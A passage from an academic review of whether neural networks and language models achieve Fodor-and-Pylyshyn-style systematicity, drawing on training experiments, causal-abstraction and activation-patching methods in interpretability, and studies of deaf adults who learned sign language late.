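Exoo and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why the lookup forms. Suppose that the adder and the first layer already work. In a simplified model, one step of training on sums with one letter changes the second layer's attention matrix W roughly as follows:

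W_new ≈ W_old + Σᵥ uᵥ (uᵥ + p)ᵀ

Here uᵥ is the label for letter v, p is a vector that marks the equals sign, and the sum runs over all the letters. The formula leaves out a correction that lowers attention to the plain number. If all these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the attention score of every labelled number rises by 1, and the score of the number with the matching label rises by 2. The step does this for all the letters together.

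That is the sort of explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, since training itself links "can look up b" to "can look up c". However, the proof assumes that training uses every letter equally often and that there are many more input positions than letters, while the experiment had 16 positions and 12 letters. The long delay with b shows that actual training can depart far from the idealized case.

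### What a generalising subnetwork relies on

The networks in these two studies ended up almost perfect, but the one in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) did not. Kumon and Yanaka trained a transformer either to translate English into Japanese or to turn English sentences into logical forms. In training, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". At test, they modified indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", or subjects, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup". The same subject pattern makes "The cake on the table burned" so hard for networks trained on COGS.

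Kumon and Yanaka then searched each trained network for a subnetwork that did better than the full network. They trained a mask that switches off individual weights and leaves the others unchanged. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| | Indirect objects | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, whole network | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| Translation, subnetwork | 91.4 | 57.0 |
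| Logical forms, whole network | 55.3 | 0.1 |
| Logical forms, subnetwork | 91.2 | 12.4 |

The networks evidently contain a better solution than the one they use. But Kumon and Yanaka trained the mask on sentences with the new patterns, so the search had information that the original network's training lacked.

To find out what information the subnetworks use, Kumon and Yanaka erased particular kinds of grammatical information from every layer, so that no linear classifier could recover it. Accuracy on indirect objects fell almost to zero when they erased everything about where phrases begin and end, but it fell by less when they erased only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects. They argue that a fully compositional solution would have failed in both cases, so the subnetwork must be getting some of its answers in another way. That is plausible, though the narrower erasure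 left information about all the other phrases in place, and the subnetwork might have used it to fill in what was missing.

The translation network developed similarly to Wu and colleagues' network. The part of its performance that survived the erasures was mostly in place by epoch 200 of 500 and then stayed constant, while the part that depended on grammar kept growing.

Erasing information about phrases attached to *direct* objects raised the subnetwork's accuracy on phrases attached to subjects, especially on logical forms. The subnetwork could apparently handle phrases on subjects to some extent, but what it had learned about objects interfered. A behavioural test would have recorded the failures but not this partial ability.

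Kumon and Yanaka also added training sentences in which a relative clause, such as "who laughed", was attached to an indirect or direct object. The whole network's accuracy on indirect objects improved by about 40 per cent in both tasks. Most of that gain disappeared when they erased the information about phrases attached to indirect objects, so the new data had strengthened the solution that uses grammar.

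### The flip rate

Li and Webb varied the training data much more widely. Their task is a shorter version of the ABA and ABB problems that Yang and colleagues gave to large models. Each prompt has one complete example and one incomplete one, such as "iac ilege iac" followed by "ks ixe", where the answer is "ks". They trained their standard network from scratch on this task alone. It has the design of GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and about 90 million parameters.

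The network developed only part of the mechanism found in large models. Three heads near the input behave like symbol abstraction heads, but there are no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, the network keeps the tokens "ks" and "ixe" in separate parts of the final residual stream, one for each role. Later layers rotate these parts depending on the rule, so that the right token ends up where the output reads it. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads appear only when there are more rules to tell apart and more uncertainty about which one applies.

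To compare many networks, they needed a single number for how far each one uses an abstract role. They call it the flip rate. Let z be the activation at the third token of the complete example. Its average over 1,000 ABA prompts is a vector e_A, and its average over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens is e_B. For a new ABA prompt, the experimenter makes this replacement in every layer:

z ← z − e_A + e_B

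For an ABB prompt, the two vectors change places. The tokens in the prompt stay the same. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network now gives the answer that the other rule requires, which is "ixe" in the example above.

A high rate means that one vector, the same for all tokens, can switch the network from one rule to the other. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the network might hold the same information in a form that adding an average vector doesn't change. As in the experiments on large models, e_B could represent the rule ABB instead of the variable B.

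### More varied data, higher flip rates

The table gives the flip rates for transformers.

| What Li and Webb varied | Less diverse | More diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Number of tokens in the vocabulary | 50: 0%; 100: 5% | 500 or more: near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

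The first row provides little evidence about mechanisms, because networks with very few examples failed on new prompts altogether. The networks with 100 tokens are more informative because they solved new problems, yet had a flip rate of only 5 per cent. With ten rules, the flip rate rose to 95 per cent, but those rules were also longer, with patterns such as ABCBA, so the number of rules may not fully explain the increase.

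The last row concerns what Li and Webb call role-token bias. With full bias, half the tokens fill only role A in training and the other half fill only role B. The network can then identify the rule without comparing the third token with the earlier ones. For example, if "dog" is always an A, any sequence with "dog" third must follow the rule ABA.

Networks at every level of bias had near-perfect scores on ordinary tests, but their flip rates fell steadily as the bias rose. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that a prompt might contain "cat dog dog", which the shortcut classifies as ABA although the rule is ABB. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, fully biased networks failed this test. With much larger vocabularies, networks passed it at every level of bias, presumably because learning to compare two tokens is easier than learning the separate roles of thousands.

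Scores on ordinary prompts could not have distinguished the biased networks from the unbiased ones. However, the high accuracy and the near-zero flip rate come from different prompts. According to Li and Webb's appendix, they measured flip rates in the bias experiments on prompts with reversed roles, which the most biased networks were already getting wrong. The near-zero flip rate therefore doesn't show what the intervention would do on the prompts those networks got right.

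The rows of the table are not strictly comparable either. The bias figures appear to come from networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, but the unbiased network in that experiment reached a flip rate of 98 per cent, while the 100-token network in the vocabulary experiment reached 5 per cent. This is probably because Li and Webb trained the unbiased network on more prompts, and the flip rate rises late in training when the vocabulary is small.

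With 50 tokens, for example, the flip rate was still 0 per cent when the network first became accurate, and rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed change grokking. A much smaller network, with two layers and half a million parameters, took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96 per cent when it did. Li and Webb think it lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. If so, a larger network can be less likely to learn the abstract solution first.

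A second task gave similar results. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network has to answer "tall", which requires linking each name to the word after it. Li and Webb swapped the binding identifiers and counted how often the answer switched to the other person's attribute. The rate was 23 per cent with a vocabulary of only five tokens, and at or near 100 per cent with larger vocabularies. Full role bias lowered the rate only to 44 per cent, which makes sense because knowing that "tall" is always an attribute does not reveal whose attribute it is.

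Other experiments suggest that variety matters more than quantity. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that image models lost 27 to 95 per cent in accuracy on unseen combinations of familiar properties. More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem, but a wider range of combinations helped. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained networks on sequences from 8 to 1,024 different sets of probabilities. The networks behaved like one of four simple predictors, depending on the number of sets and the stage of training. Two of these predictors memorise the sets used in training, and the other two generalise.

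### Taking the transformer apart

The formula for an attention head separates which positions the head attends to from what it copies, which seems well suited to variable binding. Li and Webb tested whether the network needs this separation and other features of the design. They trained each variant of the design with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, a setting in which the standard transformer has a flip rate of 100 per cent.

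| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Separate perceptron weights for each position | 100% |
| Queries, keys and values all computed in the same way | 100% |
| Attention scores from a small perceptron instead of a direct match between query and key | About 90%, varying between runs |
| Multilayer perceptron with no attention at all | 100% in all five runs |

The last network takes all the tokens as one long vector. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Role bias lowered its flip rate too, and with 100 tokens it also failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. They conclude that data diversity, rather than architecture, drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms.

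The evidence supports the narrower claim that none of the features Li and Webb removed is necessary. All the networks, including the perceptron, still represented a token with the same learned vector wherever it occurred. Li and Webb did not test a network with unrelated vectors for "dog" in first place and "dog" in third place. Such a network would have much more trouble detecting that the two match.

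The flip rate is also weaker evidence about the perceptron than about the transformer. In a transformer, the intervention changes one token position, before the network reaches the incomplete example. The perceptron has no separate positions, so Li and Webb added the vector to its entire internal state at every stage. This could flip the answer even if the perceptron had already computed that "the answer is the second of the last two tokens." The result shows that something abstract controls the answer, but Li and Webb acknowledge that they do not know how the perceptron implements it.

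### How a perceptron might compare symbols

An earlier proof seems to contradict the result. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, proved that ordinary perceptrons cannot learn relations such as "same" and "different" in a way that extends to symbols missing from the training data, however much data they get. The reason is easiest to see if every symbol has its own input unit. Training never adjusts the connections of a unit that is never active, so the network learns nothing about that symbol. Transformers can extend such relations to new symbols, and the bound on their error is

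error ≤ C √(log(1/δ)/n) + C √(1/ρ)

In this formula, n is the number of training examples, C is a constant and δ is the small probability that the bound fails. The diversity ρ is high when no symbol appears in a large share of the examples. More examples alone can't reduce the second term, but if all symbols are equally common, going from 100 to 10,000 of them multiplies ρ by 100 and cuts that term to a tenth of its size.

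This does not conflict with Li and Webb's results, because their test prompts used new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary, so their perceptron never received an unknown token. The same proof also sets a limit for transformers. Large transformers fail when they must *produce* a symbol that was absent from training, even if they only need to copy it. Lake and Baroni's network could not do this either.

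Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, challenged the negative half of the proof by showing that a plain multilayer perceptron could solve a task the proof seemed to rule out. In related experiments, both multilayer perceptrons and transformers switched from memorising to using the examples in the input as the data became more diverse, though transformers needed somewhat less diversity to switch.

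In later work, Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, showed how a perceptron can compare two symbols when each is a fixed vector of numbers. Their simplest solution has four hidden units. If s and t are the sums of the numbers in the two vectors, the network computes

f = |s + t| − ρ |s − t|

and answers "same" if f is positive. Here ρ is just a weight, unrelated to the diversity in the previous formula. For two copies of a symbol with s = 3, the difference is zero and f is 6. For symbols with sums of 3 and 1, and ρ = 10, f is 4 − 20 = −16, so the answer is "different". Two different symbols can have almost equal sums, and with ρ = 10 the network misses about 6 per cent of differences. A larger ρ reduces that number.

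This calculation does not depend on any particular symbol, so it works for symbols the network has never received. A perceptron could tell ABA from ABB by comparing the third token with the first and second in this way. It is unknown whether Li and Webb's perceptron does this, but one could check its weights for the pattern that Tong and Pehlevan found in their trained networks. In those networks, the weights from the two symbols to a hidden unit were nearly identical for units that favoured "same" and nearly opposite for units that favoured "different".

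These matching weights appeared only when the network's internal representations changed a lot during learning, which Tong and Pehlevan controlled by varying a setting. In that case, the theory predicts about 97 per cent accuracy on new symbols after training on only five, and simulations agreed closely. When the representations hardly changed, the network could still learn the task from statistical differences between the two kinds of pair, but the number of training symbols it needed could grow as fast as the square of the vectors' length. The two networks had the same architecture, so the variety of symbols a network needs in training also depends on how it learns.

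## What interventions can establish about a network's algorithm

Tong and Pehlevan could use the network's weights to check their account of how it compares two symbols. With larger networks, researchers usually have to infer the algorithm from experiments on the activations. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out in 1988 that the labels on a network's nodes have no causal effect, and the same is true of labels like "variable" or "symbol abstraction head". To decide whether such a label describes anything in the network, researchers need a definition of what it means for a network to run an algorithm and an idea of how much each kind of experiment can show.

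### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction supplies the definition. It treats both the algorithm and the network as sets of variables that depend on one another. A mapping then assigns groups of activations to the algorithm's variables and specifies which activations stand for which values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always have matching results:

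τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

Here τ maps the network's states to the algorithm's, and ω does the same for interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) expresses activation patching, circuit analysis and many other methods in these terms.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example. The input is two pairs of binary digits, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), and the task is to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal digits or both contain different ones. An obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables: B₁ is 1 if x₁ = x₂, and B₂ is 1 if x₃ = x₄. The answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

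The network's first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Let d₁ be h₁ + h₂ and d₂ be h₃ + h₄. The remaining layers compute

y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

and the network answers "yes" if y is 0. The mapping assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, and h₃ and h₄ to B₂. If the two units in a group are equal, the variable is 1. The table shows what happens when an experimenter copies B₂ from one input into another, and does the same with h₃ and h₄.

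| | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Original input: 1, 0, 1, 1 | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1: no | h = (1, 0, 0, 0), y = 0.01: no |
| Other input: 1, 1, 0, 1 | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0: no | h = (0, 0, 0, 1), y = 0.01: no |
| Original input after the patch | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0: yes | h = (1, 0, 0, 1), y = 0: yes |

The answer to both inputs is "no", so the patch can't simply have transferred an answer from one input to the other. Because y depends only on d₁ and d₂, the network matches the algorithm for all 256 combinations of original and other input.

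A rival algorithm could compare x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, then check whether those two results agree. It gives the same answers to all 16 inputs, so no behavioural test can distinguish the two algorithms, but examining the hidden layer can. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both set all four hidden units to 0, although x₁ equals x₃ only in the first. Nothing after the input layer could therefore represent whether x₁ equals x₃, as the rival algorithm requires.

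Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on a version of this task in which no groups of individual units matched B₁ and B₂. Rotating the hidden layer revealed a match between each variable and particular mixtures of units. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such mixtures by gradient descent, adjusting which part of a state to copy until patching that part has the effect the algorithm predicts. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of patches after which the network gives the predicted output. It is seldom 100 per cent, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on large models as aiming for approximate causal abstraction.

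### From decoding to prediction

Decoding a variable with a probe is the weakest of the common kinds of evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which uncorrected statistics found responses to social scenes in a dead fish. It reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, in which a simple probe predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The model had learned nothing about sentiment, but a random network can preserve a lot of information about its input words, and the probe learned to use it.

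A trained network may also contain decodable information that it doesn't use. This was true of the transformer that failed on new combinations of its hidden variables. Probes can even recover properties that vary at random in the data, according to research cited in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. Defenders of probing answer that researchers can limit the probe's complexity and compare its accuracy with that on a randomised network. These precautions help, but they don't show that the network uses what the probe finds. Decoding is more useful for ruling out hypotheses, such as the rival algorithm above.

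Ablation shows that a component matters, but often not what it represents. In the small network, setting h₃ and h₄ to 0 makes the network treat x₃ and x₄ as equal on every input, so it gets eight of the 16 inputs wrong. Setting both units to their average, 0.25, makes it treat x₃ and x₄ as different on every input, and it gets the other eight wrong. Accuracy is 50 per cent both times, which shows that the units are necessary but not that they compare x₃ with x₄. Ablation can also miss a component if another one takes over its role.

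Patching is more informative because it replaces one value with another that the network produces. The patch in the table shows that, for that pair of inputs, h₃ and h₄ affect the answer as B₂ should.

The best evidence comes from using the algorithm to predict the result of an intervention that nobody used to find it. Tang and colleagues did this by swapping two positions, and the network's attention moved to the colour their algorithm specified. Knowing a mechanism can also help researchers predict responses to unusual inputs. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give the example of CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. Some of CLIP's neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which helps explain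 the mistake and lets researchers predict mistakes with other labels.

### Effects that a patch creates

A patch can also make a network do something it never does in normal operation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that returns its input. For an input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the middle unit plus the last one. The last unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the middle one is connected but dormant, since it is always 0.

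Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and the experimenter patches in part of the state for 5, which is (5, 0, 5). Copying the last unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. But copying along the direction that mixes the first two units equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, since 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch takes the difference between the two inputs from the first unit, which has no effect on the output, and adds half of it to the second unit, which is normally dormant. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the first two units carry the input.

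Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small when it had to name the person who receives the milk from John. They used DAS to find a direction in one multilayer perceptron that seemed to represent which name came first. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47 per cent, although patching the whole perceptron slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the perceptron's output, the reduction fell to 14 per cent. A direction in the residual stream passed a similar check, so the problem doesn't affect every learned patch.

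Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check also rejects the last unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is genuine. They calculate that removing the ignored part reduces the output after the patch from 5 to 1.8, but this leaves the remaining direction shorter than it was. Patching along a direction requires restoring its length, which brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5, because the output unit reads only one direction and both reduce to it. The check therefore can't separate genuine from misleading directions in a network this simple, and Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there. In GPT-2 the perceptron's output has 768 dimensions, so genuine and misleading directions need not reduce to the same one.

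The two groups also disagree about whether the GPT-2 result was a success. The patches in the perceptron changed the predicted name at most 4.2 per cent of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often share a task, so one that reliably shifts the odds is notable even if it rarely changes the answer. That is a fair point about circuits in general, but it doesn't make this direction notable, because the perceptron as a whole doesn't reliably shift the odds.

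*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns that comparison into a general safeguard. Copying the whole state involves no training, so the network itself produces the effect at that location. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when a state is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. In the toy network the sum is exact. Changing the input from 1 to 5 raises the output by 4. The misleading direction contributes +4, the direction that mixes the first two units with opposite signs −4, and the last unit +4. The first two contributions normally cancel, but they can't when only one of them is patched.

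Patching a learned part of a state can have a larger effect than patching the whole state if the rest of the state works in the opposite direction. On one benchmark, the median DAS score was two to three times that of whole-state patching. Some researchers had taken such scores as a sign that DAS isolates features especially well. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that DAS was trained to match the network's own effect rather than produce the largest possible one, most of the excess disappeared.

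### Several algorithms in one network

Even without such artefacts, more than one explanation can pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that passed for a network with two hidden layers of three units each. The network had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, including "either, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers tried every subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each subnetwork's units had about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

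As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced that number, at least up to four gates, presumably because it left fewer spare components.

A subnetwork that computes XOR on its own may not be what produces the answer in the full network. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they passed intervention tests. Two explanations can also both be true. Wu, Geiger and Millière's network, for example, follows chains of variables and also keeps a separate shortcut for digits on line 1.

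Méloux and colleagues say that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether anyone should reject an explanation because it involves one more node than a completely different one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more varied interventions, since each new kind can eliminate explanations that passed the earlier ones. It argues that people who believe in one true algorithm need this evidence most, because their belief is of little use if the data cannot identify the algorithm.

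A pragmatist can answer that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network. A better answer for the systematicity debate is that it doesn't depend on finding a unique algorithm. If every candidate that passes the tests binds interchangeable fillers to roles, the network has the kind of structure Fodor and Pylyshyn asked about, whichever candidate is correct. Ambiguity is a problem only if a surviving candidate is a lookup table or a set of unrelated shortcuts.

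### Any algorithm in any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it if the mapping between algorithm and network can be arbitrarily complicated.

The result assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input and that some state of each layer leads to each possible output. An unrestricted mapping can then recover the input from the state, compute the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and select a replacement state that produces the required answer. The result does not apply to the small network for comparing pairs because its hidden layer discards information, which is why interventions on that network could rule out the rival algorithm. Transformers usually do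 not discard information in this way. Sutter and colleagues show that, with idealised exact numbers, a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly preserves everything about its input.

They also trained flexible mappings in practice. On the task of identifying who receives the milk, mappings to language models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy, although those models cannot do the task. On the task of comparing two pairs, a mapping to a random network scored more than 80 per cent. The mapping had evidently learned to do much of the computation itself.

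Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised an earlier version of this problem in philosophy. They argued that if running a program requires only a mapping from physical states to program states, then almost anything runs almost any program. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states, which someone could label as the successive steps of a chess program. Chalmers answered that the mapping must also hold in circumstances that didn't occur. If the opponent had made another move, the rock would have had to enter the state labelled with the program's reply to that move. Chalmers also required each component of the program's state to correspond to its own part of the system, and an ordinary rock meets neither requirement.

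Causal abstraction meets both requirements, since it tests interventions and assigns variables to separate parts, at least after a change of coordinates. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard Sutter and colleagues' result as an even stronger triviality argument. Chalmers's answer rules out the rock, but a network that preserves all its information has enough internal structure for a sufficiently contrived mapping to succeed.

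Geiger and colleagues respond by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that even a contrived mapping counts as a minimal form of implementation, because an experimenter can use it to control the network. But they argue that it explains very little unless it also predicts what the network will do with inputs outside the original sample. They cite a study of models that judged whether a price lay between two numbers. Variables located with simple linear mappings helped predict whether a model would still be right when the price was in a currency such as Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

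Sutter and colleagues found direct support for this response. Their flexible mapping generalised to new sentences when the names were familiar, but failed when they trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. Hadley asked how new a network's test sentences were, and the same question should be asked of a mapping's test sentences. If a mapping works for John and Mary but not for Ann and Pete, the apparent variable for "the recipient" may exist only in the mapping.

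Many researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings. Under this restriction, alignment in the experiments on language models roughly followed the model's progress in learning the task. The restriction is sensible but has no general justification, and it can hide real structure. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols, using a vector's direction to encode the symbol and its order of magnitude to encode the position. This scheme binds fillers to roles, but a linear mapping would miss it.

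### When "symbolic algorithm" is a finding

Experiments can establish that a network runs a symbolic algorithm only if they could have shown otherwise. They could not if the mapping between the network and the algorithm is unrestricted, so researchers need to fix the form of the mapping in advance, keep it too simple to perform the task itself, and test it on words or symbols that were not used to fit it. The same procedure should also fail on networks with random weights. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this control needs only 20 randomised versions for a test at the usual 5 per cent level.

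To show that the algorithm is symbolic, an experimenter must also be able to change fillers and roles independently, and the network's answer must change as the algorithm predicts. The subspace swaps in Wu, Geiger and Millière's network come close to this standard, since they changed letters and digits separately. If researchers learned which part of the state to swap, they should also compare the effect of swapping that part with the effect of swapping the whole state.

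The experiments must also be able to distinguish between rival explanations. In Yang and colleagues' task, the expected results were the same whether the network represented a variable or a label for the whole rule. Testing a rule that reused the variable in a different arrangement could separate these two explanations. An intervention could also test whether later heads respond to the leftover information about tokens, in which case "symbolic" would be at best an approximate description.

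Finally, researchers have to report how much of the behaviour the algorithm accounts for, and should not rewrite the algorithm just to improve the fit. When Lake and Baroni's network fails on a near-copy of a query it can solve, one could say that it made a mistake in running a general program, or that it correctly ran a program with a gap. The program with the gap fits the known answers better. Geiger and colleagues point out that the simpler program may still be the better explanation, because it allows that the network may have made a mistake and because simple algorithms tend to predict more. Whichever description correctly predicts the answers to new queries and the effects of new interventions should then count as the network's algorithm.

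## Whether a symbolic-looking circuit settles the debate

Even if an algorithm passes all these checks and binds fillers to roles, the network that runs it would still have to pass Fodor and McLaughlin's two tests, on causally active parts and on necessity. Circuit research answers the first fairly well, but it seems at first to support the critics on the second.

### Parts with effects of their own

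In 1990 nobody could change one part of a representation inside a language model and watch what happened. McCoy and colleagues have done this with GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using the tensor products that they fitted to its activations. A network that handles lists of letters gives the simplest example of the method. To change the last letter of a list from Z to U, the experimenter computes

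new activation = activation for (Q, M, Z) − T(third, Z) + T(third, U)

where T is the fitted vector for one role and one filler. The network should then behave as if the list had been Q, M, U. Unlike in activation patching, the whole change comes from an equation, with no second input.

The edits worked in GPT-OSS 90 per cent of the time on average, across 31 kinds of edit in six tasks. For example, the model answers −14 when given −2 + 3 × −4. Replacing the 3 with an 8 inside the model should change the answer to −34, and edits of this kind had the predicted effect 98 per cent of the time. Another edit moved "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model then behaved as if it had read about polite economists. Edits that moved a modifier in this way worked 98 per cent of the time for adjectives and 89 per cent for prepositional phrases.

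These results answer much of the objection that the parts of a tensor product are imaginary. An activation can be divided into parts in many ways, but edits based on sentence structure worked, while edits based only on word order did badly. The grammatical division therefore reflects something about how the model works that the division by word order does not.

The parts are less neatly localized than symbols on a tape, however. The experimenters could change a filler almost entirely by editing the activations at that one word. To change a role, they also had to edit the activations at other words, or accuracy dropped substantially. The information about which noun "polite" describes is spread across the sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition doesn't require a constituent to be in one place, so this doesn't disqualify the parts as constituents.

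There is also less evidence about operations than about parts. McCoy and colleagues leave open how later layers process the structure they found. A classical process applies to anything of the right form, but in other models researchers found partly different heads for synonyms and antonyms, and different mixtures of mechanisms for "What does Tim love?" and "Who loves tea?". The small network that follows chains of variables is better evidence for constituents than the symbol abstraction heads are, because Wu and colleagues could swap its letters and digits separately, whereas the output of the heads might be a label for a whole rule.

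### Structured representations with gaps

A network could pass the first test and still be unsystematic. McCoy and colleagues themselves suggest that a network may build structured representations only for the combinations it was trained on, which would explain why networks with such orderly representations so often fail on new ones.

They illustrate this with word2vec, a model from 2013 that gives each word a single vector. In a well-known result, which later researchers have questioned, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to the vector for "queen". But word2vec is a lookup table, so any word could have had any vector, and only training produced the relation among these four. If the word "queen" had been missing from the training text, its vector would have been arbitrary and the sum would have failed.

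In the test with "scientist", the fitted tensor products had to predict vectors for a pairing of word and role that was absent from the data used to fit them, but the language models had presumably been trained on plenty of sentences with "scientist" as the subject. The test therefore doesn't show that a model would represent "scientist" correctly as a subject without training on such sentences.

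### Dependence on the training data

Fodor and McLaughlin's second test is to explain why minds have no such gaps, and the training experiments appear to confirm their suspicion that networks cannot pass it. Li and Webb's transformers came to rely on abstract roles only when their training data were varied enough, so the design alone does not determine which kind of mechanism a network develops. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* makes the same complaint about modern AI in general. It compares techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting to Ptolemy's lock, because they improve behaviour that the underlying theory gives no reason to expect. A critic could make the same comparison for diverse training data.

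The obvious reply is that architecture alone doesn't have to explain a mind. An architecture, a learning rule and an environment might together explain why a network is systematic, which is roughly what Chalmers asked connectionists to show. In the same way, a bean seedling's biology and the light it grows in together explain why it is green, and the colour is no accident even though a seedling that sprouts in the dark comes up pale.

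Researchers can also measure the diversity of a training set before they train anything on it, whereas the only reason to believe in Ptolemy's lock was the fact it was supposed to explain. When Li and Webb varied the diversity, the flip rate changed too. Exoo and colleagues showed from the learning rule, under idealised conditions, why a network should learn to look up all its letters together. Given Aizawa's argument, classical theorists also need to explain why a learner's grammar should have no gaps, but they have no comparable account.

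The reply works better for networks than for people, partly because some of the diverse training data is already systematic. In Li and Webb's least biased training sets, every token appears in every role. Language models likewise learn from text by people who could already think both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John. This is a good explanation of why the models are systematic, but for the human species it leaves open how language became systematic.

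People also learn from much less data than large language models do. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner encounters roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while a large language model trains on trillions, and they note that models trained on human amounts have much less impressive abilities. McCoy and colleagues accept that learning as much as people do from so little data might require a predisposition towards symbols. If it does, different combinations of factors explain systematicity in children and in language models.

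The evidence on how reliably the mechanisms appear is more encouraging. Yang and colleagues found the same three types of head in several families of models. McCoy and colleagues found a good fit to tensor products in language models and in small perceptrons, recurrent networks and transformers that manipulated lists of letters. But the language models all learned from broadly similar text, so we can't infer from their agreement how far the training environment could change before the structure disappeared.

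### People who learn a first language late

If environment is also part of why people are systematic, someone who missed the usual environment might lack some systematic ability. Hardly anyone grows up without access to a language, but some deaf children in hearing families do. Miles, Hatrak and colleagues (2024), in *Argument ordering in simple sentences is affected by age of first language*, studied eleven deaf adults whose families had not signed and who first had regular contact with American Sign Language (ASL) between the ages of 9 and 21. They had used ASL for about 20 years on average by the time of the study. The comparison group was 17 deaf adults who had signed from birth.

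Everyone described drawings of simple events, such as one person pulling another. ASL normally puts the subject first, then the verb, then the object. The native signers consistently followed this order, but the late learners' word orders did not match it or one another. One late learner described a boy pulling a woman by signing "woman", "tall", "boy", "young" and "pull", in that order.

Miles and colleagues review earlier experiments that tested comprehension. In "the boy hits the girl", either person could be the one hitting, so only the word order indicates who is. Late learners had trouble with such sentences and relied on meaning and on what usually happens in the world. Someone who relied on that alone would understand a sentence about a nurse helping a patient but misread one about a patient helping a nurse. This is very close to the kind of gap in comprehension that Fodor and Pylyshyn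 said we do not find.

The experiment does not show that these adults have punctate minds. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about thought, and the results do not suggest that anyone was confused about who was pulling whom in the drawing. Miles and colleagues coded the signs by the roles in the picture and did not try to infer what the signers had in mind. Nine of the eleven late learners had also missed more than language, since they grew up abroad with little or no schooling or special help.

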